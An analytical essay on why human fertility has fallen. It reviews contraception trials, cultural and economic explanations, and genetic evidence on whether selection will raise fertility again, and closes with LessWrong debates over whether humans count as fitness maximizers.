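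The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that desired family size is important. Ashraf, Field and Lee cite him in *Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility* (2014) when discussing places where many births are unwanted even though birth control is cheap and easy to get. They infer that low contraceptive use there must depend heavily on households' demand for children.

This argument relies on desired family size, which nobody can observe directly. Parents may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they did not want a child they now have, which would make desired and actual family size look more alike than they are. People may also lower their ideal family size once they have a reliable way to reach it. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that women's stated wishes may partly reflect which contraceptives they can get. If so, a strong correlation between wanted and actual births doesn't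 show that contraceptive supply is unimportant.

The figures that supporters of family planning programmes use have a related weakness. UN DESA counts more than 250 million women who want to avoid pregnancy but don't use a modern method. This number includes both women who would slightly prefer to wait and women who are desperate to stop having children, so it doesn't measure how many would use a free contraceptive. Trials can measure this more directly.

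### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

The largest of these trials covered 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso between 2018 and 2021. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, gave randomly chosen married women free access to modern contraception for three years. These women had no fewer births than the others, and the trial was large enough to rule out even a modest reduction.

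To test whether false beliefs or social pressure might be suppressing demand for contraception, Dupas and colleagues also randomly added information and a measure aimed at social norms for some of the women. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, births did not fall when free contraception came with these additions either.

Few of these women, then, were having children mainly because they couldn't afford contraception. Some probably wanted the children, while others may have avoided contraception because of side effects or a husband's disapproval. Three years was long enough to detect postponed births, but it may have been too short for easier access to change how many children people wanted.

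### Hidden contraception in Zambia

Husbands and wives often disagree about whether to avoid a birth. In Zambia, men want 0.8 more children than their wives on average, according to a national survey that Ashraf and colleagues cite. The researchers gave 749 married women in the capital, Lusaka, a voucher for free and immediate contraception. The voucher covered injections, which a husband can't easily detect and which clinics often ran out of.

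They gave 378 of the women the voucher in private. For the other 371, they handed it to the husband with his wife present, and both had to sign it. The table shows what the women did. Its last two rows cover the 23% of the sample who did not want a child within two years and believed that their husbands wanted more children than they did.

| Outcome | Wife received voucher in private | Husband received voucher with wife present |
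|---|---|---|
| Used the voucher, all women | 53% | 43% |
| Received an injection, all women | 24% | 18% |
| Used the voucher, couples in conflict | 63% | 47% |
| Received an injection, couples in conflict | 28% | 15% |

Secrecy explains much of the difference. In later interviews, 11% of the women who had used a private voucher said they had hidden it from their husband because he would have stopped them. Some husbands objected even though they also wanted to delay having a child. In 63% of the couples in conflict, neither partner wanted a child within two years, yet the wives in these couples were still much less likely to get an injection when the husband was involved, possibly because the husbands feared losing control over later births.

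The evidence about births is weaker. Ashraf and colleagues report that using the family planning service reduced births by 27%, but they used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened if women who visited the nurse had stayed away, rather than directly comparing births in the two groups. Only about 5% of the women in the private group, or around 20 women, gave birth in the year the model covers. The detailed results also appear to show a fall of 27 percentage points, which is a much larger effect than a 27% reduction and hard to believe.

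The wider experiment included women who received no voucher. Compared with them, women with vouchers used more contraception and tried more new methods, but had no fewer births in the short or long term. A likely reason is that about 85% of the women in the trial used some form of contraception before it began, so women often used a voucher to switch methods.

These couples had sex on about two of the seven days before the first survey, which is consistent with the common account's claim that people who use contraception go on having sex. But the trial also shows that the account's claim about births should distinguish between wives and husbands. A wife may want fewer children than her husband does, and the number they have then depends partly on which of them controls the contraceptive. Two years later, however, the women most affected by private access reported less happiness, worse health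 and less peace of mind than similar women whose husbands had been involved.

### Programmes that reduced births

In Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, female health workers began regularly visiting married women at home in 1977, offering them a choice of contraceptive methods and help with side effects. Births fell well below the level in neighbouring villages that had only the ordinary government services.

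The organisers did not assign villages to the programme at random, so other differences between the two areas may have contributed to the result. Besides lowering the price, home visits save women a journey, which matters where custom keeps them close to home, and a trusted visitor may change their opinion of contraception or of large families. A programme like this can therefore cut K far more than free supplies at a distant clinic would.

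A radio campaign in Burkina Faso reduced births by 10% without supplying contraceptives. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2021), in *The Media or the Message*, randomly chose 8 of 16 local stations to broadcast an intensive family planning campaign for two and a half years, and gave radios to 1,500 women. The campaign changed what women believed about contraception but not how many children they wanted. Among women whose local station did not carry the campaign, those given a radio used less contraception, so the fall in births must have come from the campaign broadcasts.

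The two results from Burkina Faso are hard to reconcile. A campaign that corrects the belief that injections cause sterility could persuade women who would refuse them even if they were free. But Dupas and colleagues also provided information, and births still did not fall. The radio campaign may have been more convincing because it was long and reached whole communities, though neither trial tested this.

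All of these programmes made contraception easier to get in places where families were still fairly large. The common account also implies that births would recover if contraception became harder to get in a country like South Korea, but no trial has tested that. Unplanned births would probably rise at first. However, couples in nineteenth-century Europe limited their families with much worse methods, so couples today with an equally strong wish to avoid births would probably find ways to do so.

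### Whether small families leave more descendants later

Having few children could still increase parents' fitness if those children grew up richer and had more children of their own, leaving the parents with more descendants in later generations.

The gain would have to be large. If one couple has four children and each of them has two, the couple has eight grandchildren. A couple with two children can match this only if each of them has four. Wealth adds to fitness only when a descendant uses it to raise more children. If descendants instead have as many children as the original couple did, the first couple has 64 great-grandchildren and the second has 8. A famine that favoured rich families could leave the second couple with more surviving descendants, but only if members of its line were more than eight times as likely to survive.

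Modern data are evidence against the idea that having fewer children and investing more in each leads to more descendants. Higher income and education generally go with lower fertility, a link that the United Nations describes as robust. Fertility had fallen below replacement in 21 countries by 1970, nearly two generations ago. That is long enough for the grandchildren of small families to have started having more children if the idea were right. In countries where fertility is very low today, the United Nations thinks a return to 2.1 births per woman within 30 years is very unlikely.

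National averages can't rule out the idea that having fewer children leaves parents with more descendants in the long run, because they don't follow individual families and conditions for parents have changed over time. Comparing the descendants of large and small families in the same society is a better test. Researchers have done this with several generations of Swedish families and with men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. In both places, people from smaller families tended to do better economically or in education, but their parents did not end up with more descendants.

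A preference for a few successful children could still have evolved because it once led to more descendants. Where a child without land or a dowry could hardly marry, parents who divided their property among eight children might have had fewer grandchildren than parents who divided it among four. A child's success would then have been a good proxy for the number of later descendants. Parents today may pursue the same proxy even though poorer children now also survive, marry and have children.

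### Status as a competing proxy

Status used to bring food, mates and allies, so people who sought it probably left more descendants. In many modern societies, people gain status through long education and a demanding career, during the years when they could most easily have children. If the desire for status has become a proxy that competes with reproduction, low fertility is a form of mismatch. Contraception contributes by letting people pursue status without giving up sex.

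This explanation fits the trend towards later parenthood and the lower fertility of educated people. It could also help explain why many people have fewer children than they say they want. According to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, the UN's population fund surveyed 14,000 people in 14 countries for *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025). Nearly one in five expected to have fewer children than they would like, or none. But expensive housing or insecure work could lead people who care little about status to give the same answers.

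Careers explain the first European fertility declines less well, because few women had careers then. They also don't obviously explain why fertility in 2025 was only 0.87 births per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, quoted by Qazinform). The status explanation could still hold if status takes different forms in different places, but to test it, researchers would first have to measure what brings status in each place and then check whether it competes with having children.

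### Investment in fewer children

The United Nations gives a more economic explanation. As countries industrialise, parents gain less from having many children, more children survive, and parents spend more on each child's education, food and health care, so they choose to have fewer. This can explain why fertility fell in Europe without modern contraception, and why the decline spread to other continents as they developed. It is also consistent with the Swedish and Albuquerque findings, because parents who want their children to do well may have fewer children even if this leaves them with fewer descendants.

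The idea that parents have fewer children so they can invest more in each doesn't explain why some people have none. High expected costs may put people off a first child as well as a third, but that explanation also depends on what adults would have to give up, not only on helping each child succeed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick combine the two ideas, suggesting that modern societies make larger families more expensive while reducing the economic and social disadvantages of staying childless. They describe this as speculative, and think that no single cause they examined, from housing to smartphones, can explain a decline this large.

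### Cultural transmission

People also learn from friends, teachers and the media how many children to want and how to avoid having more. The United Nations treats the spread of new ideas about family size and contraception as the second main cause of the transition, alongside economic change. This spread could help explain why fertility in much of Latin America and East Asia fell much faster than it had in Europe. Countries that started later could adopt ideas and methods already developed elsewhere.

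An ideal of small families can spread even though the people who hold it have fewer children to pass it on to, provided that enough children from large families adopt it. In a simple model, couples with the small-family ideal have two children and all other couples have four. Children start with their parents' ideal, but in each generation a fifth of those from large families switch to the small-family one.

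If 10% of couples hold the small-family ideal at first, their children make up only about 5% of the next generation. If a fifth of the other children then adopt the ideal, its share rises to 24%. The share eventually settles at 40%, where the losses from having fewer children balance the gains from switching. In this model the final share is twice the proportion that switches, so if half or more of the children from large families switch, every couple eventually holds the small-family ideal.

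Culture can spread a behaviour within a few generations even if it lowers the fitness of those who adopt it, because children can acquire an ideal from anybody but get their genes only from their parents. A small-family ideal resembles the liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, in that both can spread while lowering their host's fitness. However, people can judge an idea and may adopt it because it makes their lives better.

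The model assumes that people switch towards small families and doesn't explain why they rarely switch the other way. The radio experiment by Glennerster and colleagues shows that the direction can vary, since radios reduced contraceptive use where the campaign was not on air. The experiment only partly supports the cultural explanation, because the campaign changed women's views of contraception but not the number of children they wanted. A cultural theory probably can't explain why the small-family ideal prevailed in so many countries without including the economic and status motives that made it attractive.

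## Genetic evidence on whether selection is changing the proxies

When an ideal of small families spreads, people who resist it leave more descendants. If their resistance is partly inherited, selection will gradually make it more common. Contraception strengthens this selection by changing which motives lead to births.

As an invented example, suppose that before contraception, couples with an unusually strong desire for children have 6.2 on average and other couples have 6. The desire leads to only about 3% more children, because sex produces most of the births either way. With contraception, the first group might have 2.5 children and the second 1.5, which is about 67% more. A heritable desire for children would then spread much faster, while a strong sex drive would no longer add many births.

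People also have more children for reasons other than wanting them, such as disliking contraception, forgetting to take their pills or having little interest in a long education. Selection favours any heritable trait that raises births, just as it gave black snakes both a smaller gape and a reluctance to attack toads. So evidence that genes affect family size doesn't establish that the desire for children is getting stronger.

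### Heritability and the breeder's equation

The *heritability* of a trait, written h², is the share of its variance in a population that comes from additive genetic effects, meaning the effects of separate gene variants that add up. If family size has a heritability of 0.2, these effects account for a fifth of the variance between people, but the figure can't be used to work out how much genes contributed to one person's number of children. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, stress that a figure for one population can't be carried over to another.

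Breeders use heritability to predict how far a trait will move in one generation:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If height has a heritability of 0.3, a farmer who breeds only from maize plants 10 centimetres taller than average can expect the next crop to be 3 centimetres taller than the last, on average.

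With family size, nobody has to choose the parents, because people with more children contribute more to the next generation. Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, an average of 1.5. Of their six children, one has a mother with one child, two have a mother with two, and three have a mother with three. Counting each mother once per child gives an average of 2.33, so S is 2.33 − 1.5 = 0.83. In general, S for family size is the variance divided by the mean.

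If the mean is 1.6 children and the standard deviation is 1.3, the variance is 1.69 and S is 1.69/1.6, or about 1.06. With a heritability of 0.2,

R = 0.2 × 1.06 ≈ 0.21

If nothing else changed, the average family would grow from 1.6 children to 1.8 in one generation and pass the replacement level of 2.1 within three.

This is surprisingly fast, given the earlier calculation in which a variant with a 5% advantage took 94 generations to rise from 1% of a population to 50%. But that calculation followed a single rare variant. If thousands of common variants each affect family size a little, a slight change in the frequency of each is enough to move the average.

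The prediction depends heavily on nothing else changing. Between the 1960s and 2024, or about two generations, the global fertility rate fell by nearly three children per woman, while selection at the calculated rate would have added only about 0.4. The heritability may also be lower than 0.2. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, from a study of birth intervals that controlled carefully for outside influences. This would reduce the response to 0.16 per generation.

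### How heritability changes with social conditions

The number of children people have can be heritable after conditions change, because genetic variants that had little effect before can start to matter, and selection will not yet have removed the differences. Without such a change, it should in theory not be heritable, because variants that lead to more offspring replace the others, which uses up genetic variation in fitness. Mills and Tropf report that this argument, which goes back to Fisher's theorem, discouraged geneticists from studying fertility.

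Fisher found a correlation of 0.20 between the family sizes of parents and children among about 2,000 British aristocrats. He doubled it, because a child shares half of a parent's genes, and concluded that genes explained 40% of the variance in family size. This assumes that parents pass on nothing besides genes that affects family size, which is unlikely, since they also pass on money and education.

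Twin studies try to separate genetic inheritance from the effects of a shared upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both types usually grow up together. If a shared upbringing makes both types equally alike, heritability is roughly twice the difference between their correlations. Among Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959, the correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.34. A fuller statistical model gave about 0.30. In that model, the rest of the variance came from measurement error and influences that twins don't share, such as their partners.

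Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied Danish twins born over a longer period and found that genetic influence on fertility varied with birth year. Genes explained about 30–50% of the variance among women born in 1880–90 and after 1955, but much less among those born earlier or in between. Genetic influence was generally smaller in men. The table gives some of Mills and Tropf's collected estimates for women.

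| Women studied | Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, born 1880–90 | Number of children | 0.43 |
| Sweden, born 1915–29 | Number of children | 0.24 |
| Denmark, born 1953–59 | Number of children | about 0.30 |
| UK, born 1930–39 | Age at first birth | 0.35 |
| Denmark, born 1931–52 | Age at first birth | 0.002 |
| Denmark, born 1953–59 | Age at first attempt to conceive | 0.52 |

The demographer J. Richard Udry had suggested that such swings occur because inherited inclinations make little difference where strict norms settle when people marry and how many children they have, but matter more where people are free to choose. Results from the Dutch province of Zeeland fit this idea. Among 100,000 pairs of siblings born there between 1810 and 1870, heritability rose as fertility began to fall, especially for women in towns and in areas with a liberal religious climate. *Parents face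 quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* also reports higher heritability in decades when people had fewer children. But it estimates heritability by doubling the correlation between relatives, as Fisher did, so its figures may include the effects of upbringing.

Some of the variation probably comes from the methods. Studies of age at first birth usually leave out childless women. Mills and Tropf describe British twin data in which including them changed the estimates considerably, but in no consistent direction.

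If Udry is right, selection on family size is stronger in societies where people choose freely, but the result is harder to predict. A variant that leads to more children under one generation's conditions may have no effect under the next generation's. If the genetic effects on family size in the two generations have a correlation of only 0.5, the response to selection is half as large. With a heritability of 0.15, it falls to 0.08 children per generation.

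### Genes for wanting children

The twin studies also contain some evidence about motives. *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues, 2001) found a stronger genetic influence on the age at which Danish twins first tried to conceive than on how many children they had. Trying to conceive is a decision, so this influence is unlikely to be purely physical. Mills and Tropf describe an American study in which some of the genetic influence on family size operated through the number of children people wanted.

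However, only about 10% of the genetic variance in the Danish twins' number of children was related to genetic variance in the age at which they first tried to have a child. With a heritability of 0.30, that is 3% of the total variance. If selection acted only through this part, the breeder's equation with the same S would predict a rise of 0.03 children per generation. The age at first attempt is a narrow measure of how much somebody wants children, so the true figure could be larger, but the study doesn't show that it is.

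### Genome-wide studies

Twin studies estimate how much genes influence a trait without identifying the genes involved. A *genome-wide association study* tests millions of variants in many people's DNA to find those associated with a trait. Because there are so many tests, researchers accept a result only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

In *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (2016), Barban and colleagues combined data on age at first birth from 251,151 people and on number of children from 343,072. They found 12 regions of the genome associated with one or both. According to Progress Educational Trust, these regions explain up to 1% of the variance in age at first birth and 0.2% of the variance in number of children. With the S used above, selection on those regions alone would add about two children per thousand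 women in a generation.

The known regions explain so little partly because each variant has a tiny effect. *Complex genetics of female fertility* reports that common variants together accounted for 29% of the variance in age at first birth in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most of the variants responsible therefore remain unidentified. Studies that pool many countries and generations will also tend to miss variants whose effects depend on local conditions, and the twin data suggest there could be many of these.

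A larger search by Mathieson and colleagues in 2023, covering 785,604 people of European descent, found 43 genomic regions associated with number of children or childlessness, according to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*. These regions were also linked to the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones and endometriosis, a disease that can reduce fertility. Venkatesh, Wittemans and colleagues looked for variants associated with infertility itself in *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits* (2025). Selection on variants like these could raise the number of births by improving people's ability to conceive, without changing what they want.

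A *polygenic score* predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many of a person's genetic variants. People whose scores predict more children tend to have fewer years of schooling. If the link is causal, selection may be weakening the traits that keep people in education, such as ambition, patience or a liking for study. Under the earlier explanation of low fertility, it would then be reducing a proxy that competes with having children. But the correlation could also arise because families that differ genetically also differ in income and upbringing.

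### Forecasts of a recovery

Burger and DeLong (2016) argue in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?* that demographers should not assume that declines in fertility are permanent, because genes partly influence the traits involved. Collins and Page (2018) turn this argument into a forecast in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* by adding heritability to the United Nations' population projections.

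Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* summarises a paper that assumes family size has a heritability of 0.3 and generations last 30 years. In the paper's projection, world fertility begins to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 if family size is not heritable. Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* calls the idea highly plausible but notes that the paper rests on strong assumptions. The most important is that fertility would otherwise stop falling near replacement level. If social changes keep pushing it down, the same genetic response may only slow the decline.

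One of the paper's two authors made a more modest claim in a reply on Overcoming Bias. He said heritability acts against the decline in fertility, agreed it was fair to ask whether fertility would rise back above replacement, and called for more research on how culture interacts with heritability.

Jason Collins and Oliver Richards made a bolder forecast in an earlier working paper. According to the abstract quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, they proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a general return to above-replacement levels. They argued that past shocks had lowered fertility and temporarily raised its heritability, so "high-fertility" genotypes would come to dominate. South Korea and Singapore are now below one child per woman, so that rise doesn't look like the start of a general recovery. This counts against the forecast's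 timing more than its logic, since a few decades is about one generation.

Even strong inheritance doesn't guarantee a recovery. If a population consists of two groups that stay separate, one averaging 1.2 children and the other 1.8, the second group will eventually make up almost everyone. Average fertility will rise towards 1.8, but the population will keep shrinking. Genetic inheritance is less restrictive than a tradition passed down unchanged within separate groups, because new combinations of variants can produce people who want more children than either of their parents did.

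### Cultural change against selection

In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist present a model in which culture can hold fertility down. They distinguish between a preference for small or large families, which children inherit from their parents, and the way people live, which they may copy from others. At the start, 80% of the population prefers small families. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, the preference for large families always takes over eventually. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate.

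The earlier model of a small-family ideal shows why the rate matters. In it, 40% of couples adopted the ideal and had two children instead of four, so the average was 3.2. Suppose some people inherit a resistance that halves their chance of adopting the ideal. Only 20% of them adopt it, so they average 3.6 children, 12.5% more than the average of 3.2. With that advantage, they would take about 12 generations, or about 350 years, to grow from a third of the population to two thirds.

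In that time, a new ideal could easily appear that appeals to them as much as to everyone else. A person who inherits a resistance to religious or political arguments for small families might still stop at one child because of a demanding career or expensive housing. Selection would then have to start again on a different trait. But a general desire for children could keep family sizes up under many lifestyles, and selection would favour it under all of them. Whether cultural change can keep outpacing selection therefore depends on how general the inherited resistance is, which the twin and genome-wide studies haven't established.

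### Variants linked to smoking and alcohol

Selection could also weaken the appeal of drugs if people inclined to heavy use leave fewer descendants. Mostafavi, Berisa and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying genetic variants that affect viability in large cohorts*, looked for variants that affect survival. A variant that shortens life becomes rarer among people who reach old age. Most UK Biobank participants were too young for a direct test, so the team compared the participants' DNA with the ages at which 88,595 of their fathers and 71,783 of their mothers had died.

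One variant, near the nicotine receptor gene *CHRNA3*, tends to make smokers smoke more. It was steadily less common among participants whose fathers had lived longer, but there was no comparably strong trend with mothers' lifespans. A likely reason is that more men smoked. In 1970, around 70% of middle-aged British men did, compared with 50% of women.

The result is good evidence that the variant shortens some men's lives, but not that it lowers their fitness. Everyone in the comparison had at least one child, so the comparison leaves out smokers who died before becoming parents. Most men who die of smoking in their sixties have already had all their children. *Variants near CHRNA3/5 and APOE have age- and sex-related effects* concludes that selection has probably not acted on the variant's effect on lifespan, because that effect depends on the modern risk of nicotine dependence.

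Mostafavi and colleagues argue that selection can act on harm late in life. They found very few common variants with large effects on survival in old age, although mutation should produce such variants repeatedly, and infer that selection has kept the others rare. Selection could act at these ages because older men can still father children and older people of both sexes can help their relatives. But it takes many generations to make a variant rare, and cigarettes are recent. By 2000 the share of middle-aged British men who smoked had fallen to 36%. The variant can't increase smoking in men who never smoke, so selection against it must have weakened within a generation.

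The same data show why survival can't be used as a measure of fitness. Variants that predict a later first birth were associated with longer-lived mothers, but participants who carried more of them had fewer siblings. Selection could favour or oppose such variants, depending on whether the gain in survival outweighs the loss of births.

Alcohol has had much longer to affect human evolution. The body first turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then into harmless acetate. Many people in East Asia carry a variant of the gene *ALDH2* that slows the second step, so drinking makes them flush and feel ill, and they are much less likely to become alcoholics. A variant of another gene, *ADH1B*, speeds up the first step and also lowers the risk. The DNA around this *ADH1B* variant shows signs of recent selection in East Asian populations.

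Deaths from heavy drinking may have caused that selection, but the genetic pattern doesn't identify the cause, which could have been some other effect of the variant on health. If alcohol was the cause, selection made one substitute unpleasant without removing the wider appetite for reward that makes other drugs appealing.

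## Whether humans count as a failure by the measure of fitness

Suppose a healthy man has two children in a country where people average 1.6, and he has never donated sperm. Whether he has failed by the measure of fitness depends on whether the comparison is with the national average or with the number of children he could have had as a donor.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| His opportunities | His two children and the number he could have had | Far fewer than possible |
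| Copies of his gene variants | His two children and the average of 1.6 | 25% more copies than average |
| Total human numbers | Two children per couple and the 2.1 that keep a population constant | Slightly too few |
| His choices | Children he would raise and genetic offspring he would never meet | He wants only the children he would raise |

The choice of measure matters just as much for humans in general. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, AI risk researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) claims that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. His critics answer that humans have done extremely well by the measure of fitness. Much of this dispute took place on the online forum LessWrong, and the two sides often had different measures in mind.

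They were also often answering different questions, because attaining fitness isn't the same as wanting it. Rabbits have many descendants without any idea of fitness, while an infertile couple who long for ten children want something close to it but attain very little. Counting children shows only what people attain, so evidence about what they want has to come from what they choose when they know the consequences.

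### Total human numbers

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are an enormous success. He scores humans more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. That roughly matches the difference in population size, since there are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell regards contraception as a detail, and thinks a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out. He infers that such failures are uncommon because nobody has found the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs.

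The missing ruins are weak evidence. As one reply to Cannell points out, intelligence may be so rare that humans are the first case, in which case there would be no ruins however often intelligent species fail. Cannell's standard for success is also very low, because a species whose population fell by 99% would still meet it.

Population growth shows that human motives can serve fitness in unfamiliar conditions. People who wanted comfort and healthy children invented sanitation and vaccines, and the population grew over the last two centuries mainly because fewer people died young. Similar wants now lead people to have small families, and where very few children die, further gains in survival can't make up for the lower number of births.

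Another commenter would measure success by a species' total body mass, which puts only cattle ahead of humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, so a species can do very well by this kind of measure whatever its members want.

### Copies of a gene variant

Cannell's critics object that selection favours variants that increase their share of the population's genes, not the species' total numbers, so a variant can spread even as the population shrinks. Non-helping spread this way in the earlier example until everyone was worse off. One of Cannell's defenders replies that, by this measure, a variant that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if its share reached 100%. Cannell adds that selection also acts between groups and species, which works against such variants in the long run.

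The example shows that nobody would want to maximise a variant's share. But selection within a species favours variants like this one whether or not the result is worth having, and it usually spreads them much faster than competition between species can remove them.

However, humanity as a whole can't succeed or fail by this measure, because the variants' shares always add up to 100%. If every couple had one child, the population would halve in a generation, but on average no variant's share would change. If one couple in ten had four children and the rest had one, the larger families would produce 31% of the next generation and the other couples 69%. It is therefore more useful to ask whether individuals do what would spread their own variants.

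### Fitness as measure or target

If fitness was never the target of selection, humans can't have missed that target by pursuing something else. Kaj Sotala makes this objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*.

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, and breeds all the light ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm. The variant for lightness then leaves 45 copies for every original copy, and the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These figures are the variants' fitness. They measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness, but the breeder wants light moths, not high fitness.

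In nature, birds select moths, much as a breeder would, by eating the ones they can see. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection has no constant target, only a changing set of favoured traits. In humans, selection favoured an interest in sex, care for children and many other motives, which people still have. Sotala also doubts that contraception was a sharp break with the past, because some foragers limit their families through infanticide and neglect. A commenter objects that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already borne the heavy burden of pregnancy.

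*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports Sotala's description of fitness. It examines four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each. Philosophers disagree about whether to define selection by differences in fitness or by a trait's causal effects, as Jeler explains in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*.

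The main rebuttal, from a comment on Sotala's essay, is that selecting for traits and selecting for fitness are two descriptions of the same process. Long fur helps an animal in a cold climate and short fur helps it in a warm one, but the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short" helps in both, and some animals have evolved such a rule. A version extended to cover every environment would amount to doing whatever raises fitness. Animals don't carry this complete rule because it would be far too complex, and the burden of a brain that could work it out would outweigh the benefit.

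The rebuttal is right about how selection works. A breeder's taste for light moths explains why they breed. In the wild, dark moths in soot and light moths in clean air both spread because they are camouflaged, but camouflage doesn't explain why long fur spreads in the cold or why an interest in sex spread in humans. All these traits spread because they raised reproductive success. Unlike a list of traits that spread in the past, fitness also helps to predict which traits will spread next, such as a desire for children where contraception is common. But Sotala has a point about blame. Selection can only act on behaviour in situations that have arisen, so it couldn't have favoured using sperm banks among early humans, who had none.

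### What somebody who wanted only fitness would do

Modern men do have that chance. According to a reply to *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a man can have hundreds of offspring by donating sperm through clinics or private arrangements, at little cost beyond travel. Most men have no more than two children, so they are passing up an increase of more than 10,000%. By comparison, the ability to digest milk as an adult, which was under the strongest selection researchers have found in recent human evolution, gave an advantage of about 5%.

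Legal limits reduce the gain for men who donate through clinics. BioEdge (2025) reports a cap of 15 children per donor in Germany and ten families per donor in the United Kingdom. A German father of two who reached the cap would have 17 genetic children, eight and a half times as many as before. The United States has only guidelines, which recommend at most 25 children per donor in a population of 800,000, so a donor willing to travel could have many more.

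A man who cared only about inclusive fitness would also recruit his relatives to have more children, because 100 extra children for his brother would count as much as 50 of his own, and 100 for a first cousin would count as much as 12 or 13. He would live on very little and spend the rest of his income on surrogate mothers.

This is harder for a woman, since donating eggs requires hormone injections and a minor operation. But Ben Pace, commenting on Soares's post, suspects that many women could have 50 to 100 children if other women carried the pregnancies.

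Very few people do anything like this. The reply about sperm donation puts the share of men who pass up the opportunity at about 99.999%. That figure is a guess, but even if the remaining men were a hundred times as common as it implies, they would be only one in a thousand. BioEdge does mention some men who travel around Europe trying to have as many children as possible.

Payment for donors is further evidence that few people want fitness itself. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that sperm and egg banks pay donors, rather than donors paying them. One sperm donor can supply several families, so a small minority of eager men could meet the demand for free. Banks screen donors, so they may have to pay to get enough suitable ones, but suitable volunteers should be easy to find if many men wanted fitness.

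If millions of men volunteered, clinics would turn most of them away, because only a limited number of women want donor sperm. The comparison therefore shows what individual men want, not how many children humanity could have had.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, who disagrees with Soares, points out that such strategies provoke social disapproval. A rich woman who paid many surrogates would probably face a backlash, and other people might shun her children. This reasonably explains why nobody uses surrogates on a huge scale, but it is a much weaker explanation for why so few men donate sperm at a clinic.

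Tekofsky also argues that somebody too frightened to carry out the best plan can still be maximising fitness over the remaining options. This goes too far, because if every competing motive counts as a limit on a person's options, no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim. A man who stays at home to watch television would also be maximising fitness, given how much he likes television.

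The effort of thinking up strange ways to have descendants doesn't explain the behaviour either. That effort probably wasn't worthwhile for human ancestors, as a comment on *Some humans are fitness maximizers* suggests, but today a man can learn about sperm donation from a single sentence, and he usually still doesn't donate.

### The desire for children

People who ignore sperm banks may still badly want children. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that many couples stop using contraception because they want a child, and that some go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. IVF is expensive, often unpleasant and doesn't involve sex, so couples' willingness to go through it is good evidence that the desire for children isn't just a by-product of the desire for sex. In a survey that Sotala cites, only 22%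 of people had no children and didn't want any.

But most people who want children want a few, not as many as possible. *The curious case* itself raises the possibility of a cap on the reward, so that having sixteen descendants feels no better than having three. A couple who have two children through IVF may be satisfied, although a third would add as much to their fitness as the second did. A desire that a small family can satisfy may have promoted fitness well enough when people had less control over family size.

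Some people may want more than this. Tekofsky says she knows people, mostly women, who base all their major decisions on the quality and number of their children. She developed the claim in a separate post, which she later marked *Deprecated*.

Rob Bensinger, also commenting on Soares's post, suggests a way to distinguish such parents from people who want only fitness. Birth rates tend to be lower in richer countries, so having many poor children might lead to more descendants than having a few prosperous ones. Someone who wanted only descendants would seriously consider this plan, so a parent who finds it repellent cares about the children's welfare for its own sake. In the Swedish and Albuquerque studies described earlier, parents who had fewer, more successful children didn't gain any descendants by it, which makes the choice less hypothetical.

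### Children without their parents' DNA

Soares also asks whether parents care that their children have genomes. *A lot of people want kids* describes an imaginary treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The treatment makes the person immune to every illness and extends their healthy life without changing their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would eventually use it if it were cheap and reliable. They infer that most people don't care about genetic fitness at all.

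This is a prediction, because the technology doesn't exist. It is plausible for parents who already love the child, but the scenario doesn't cleanly separate caring about children from caring about fitness. It leaves open whether treated children can have children of their own. If they can't, some parents would object because they want grandchildren. If they can, and the new machinery passes on the family's looks and temperament, it is debatable whether the parents have given up anything that selection favours. The treatment also brings an enormous health benefit, so parents who accept it show only that they value their child's DNA less than that benefit. They might still value the DNA.

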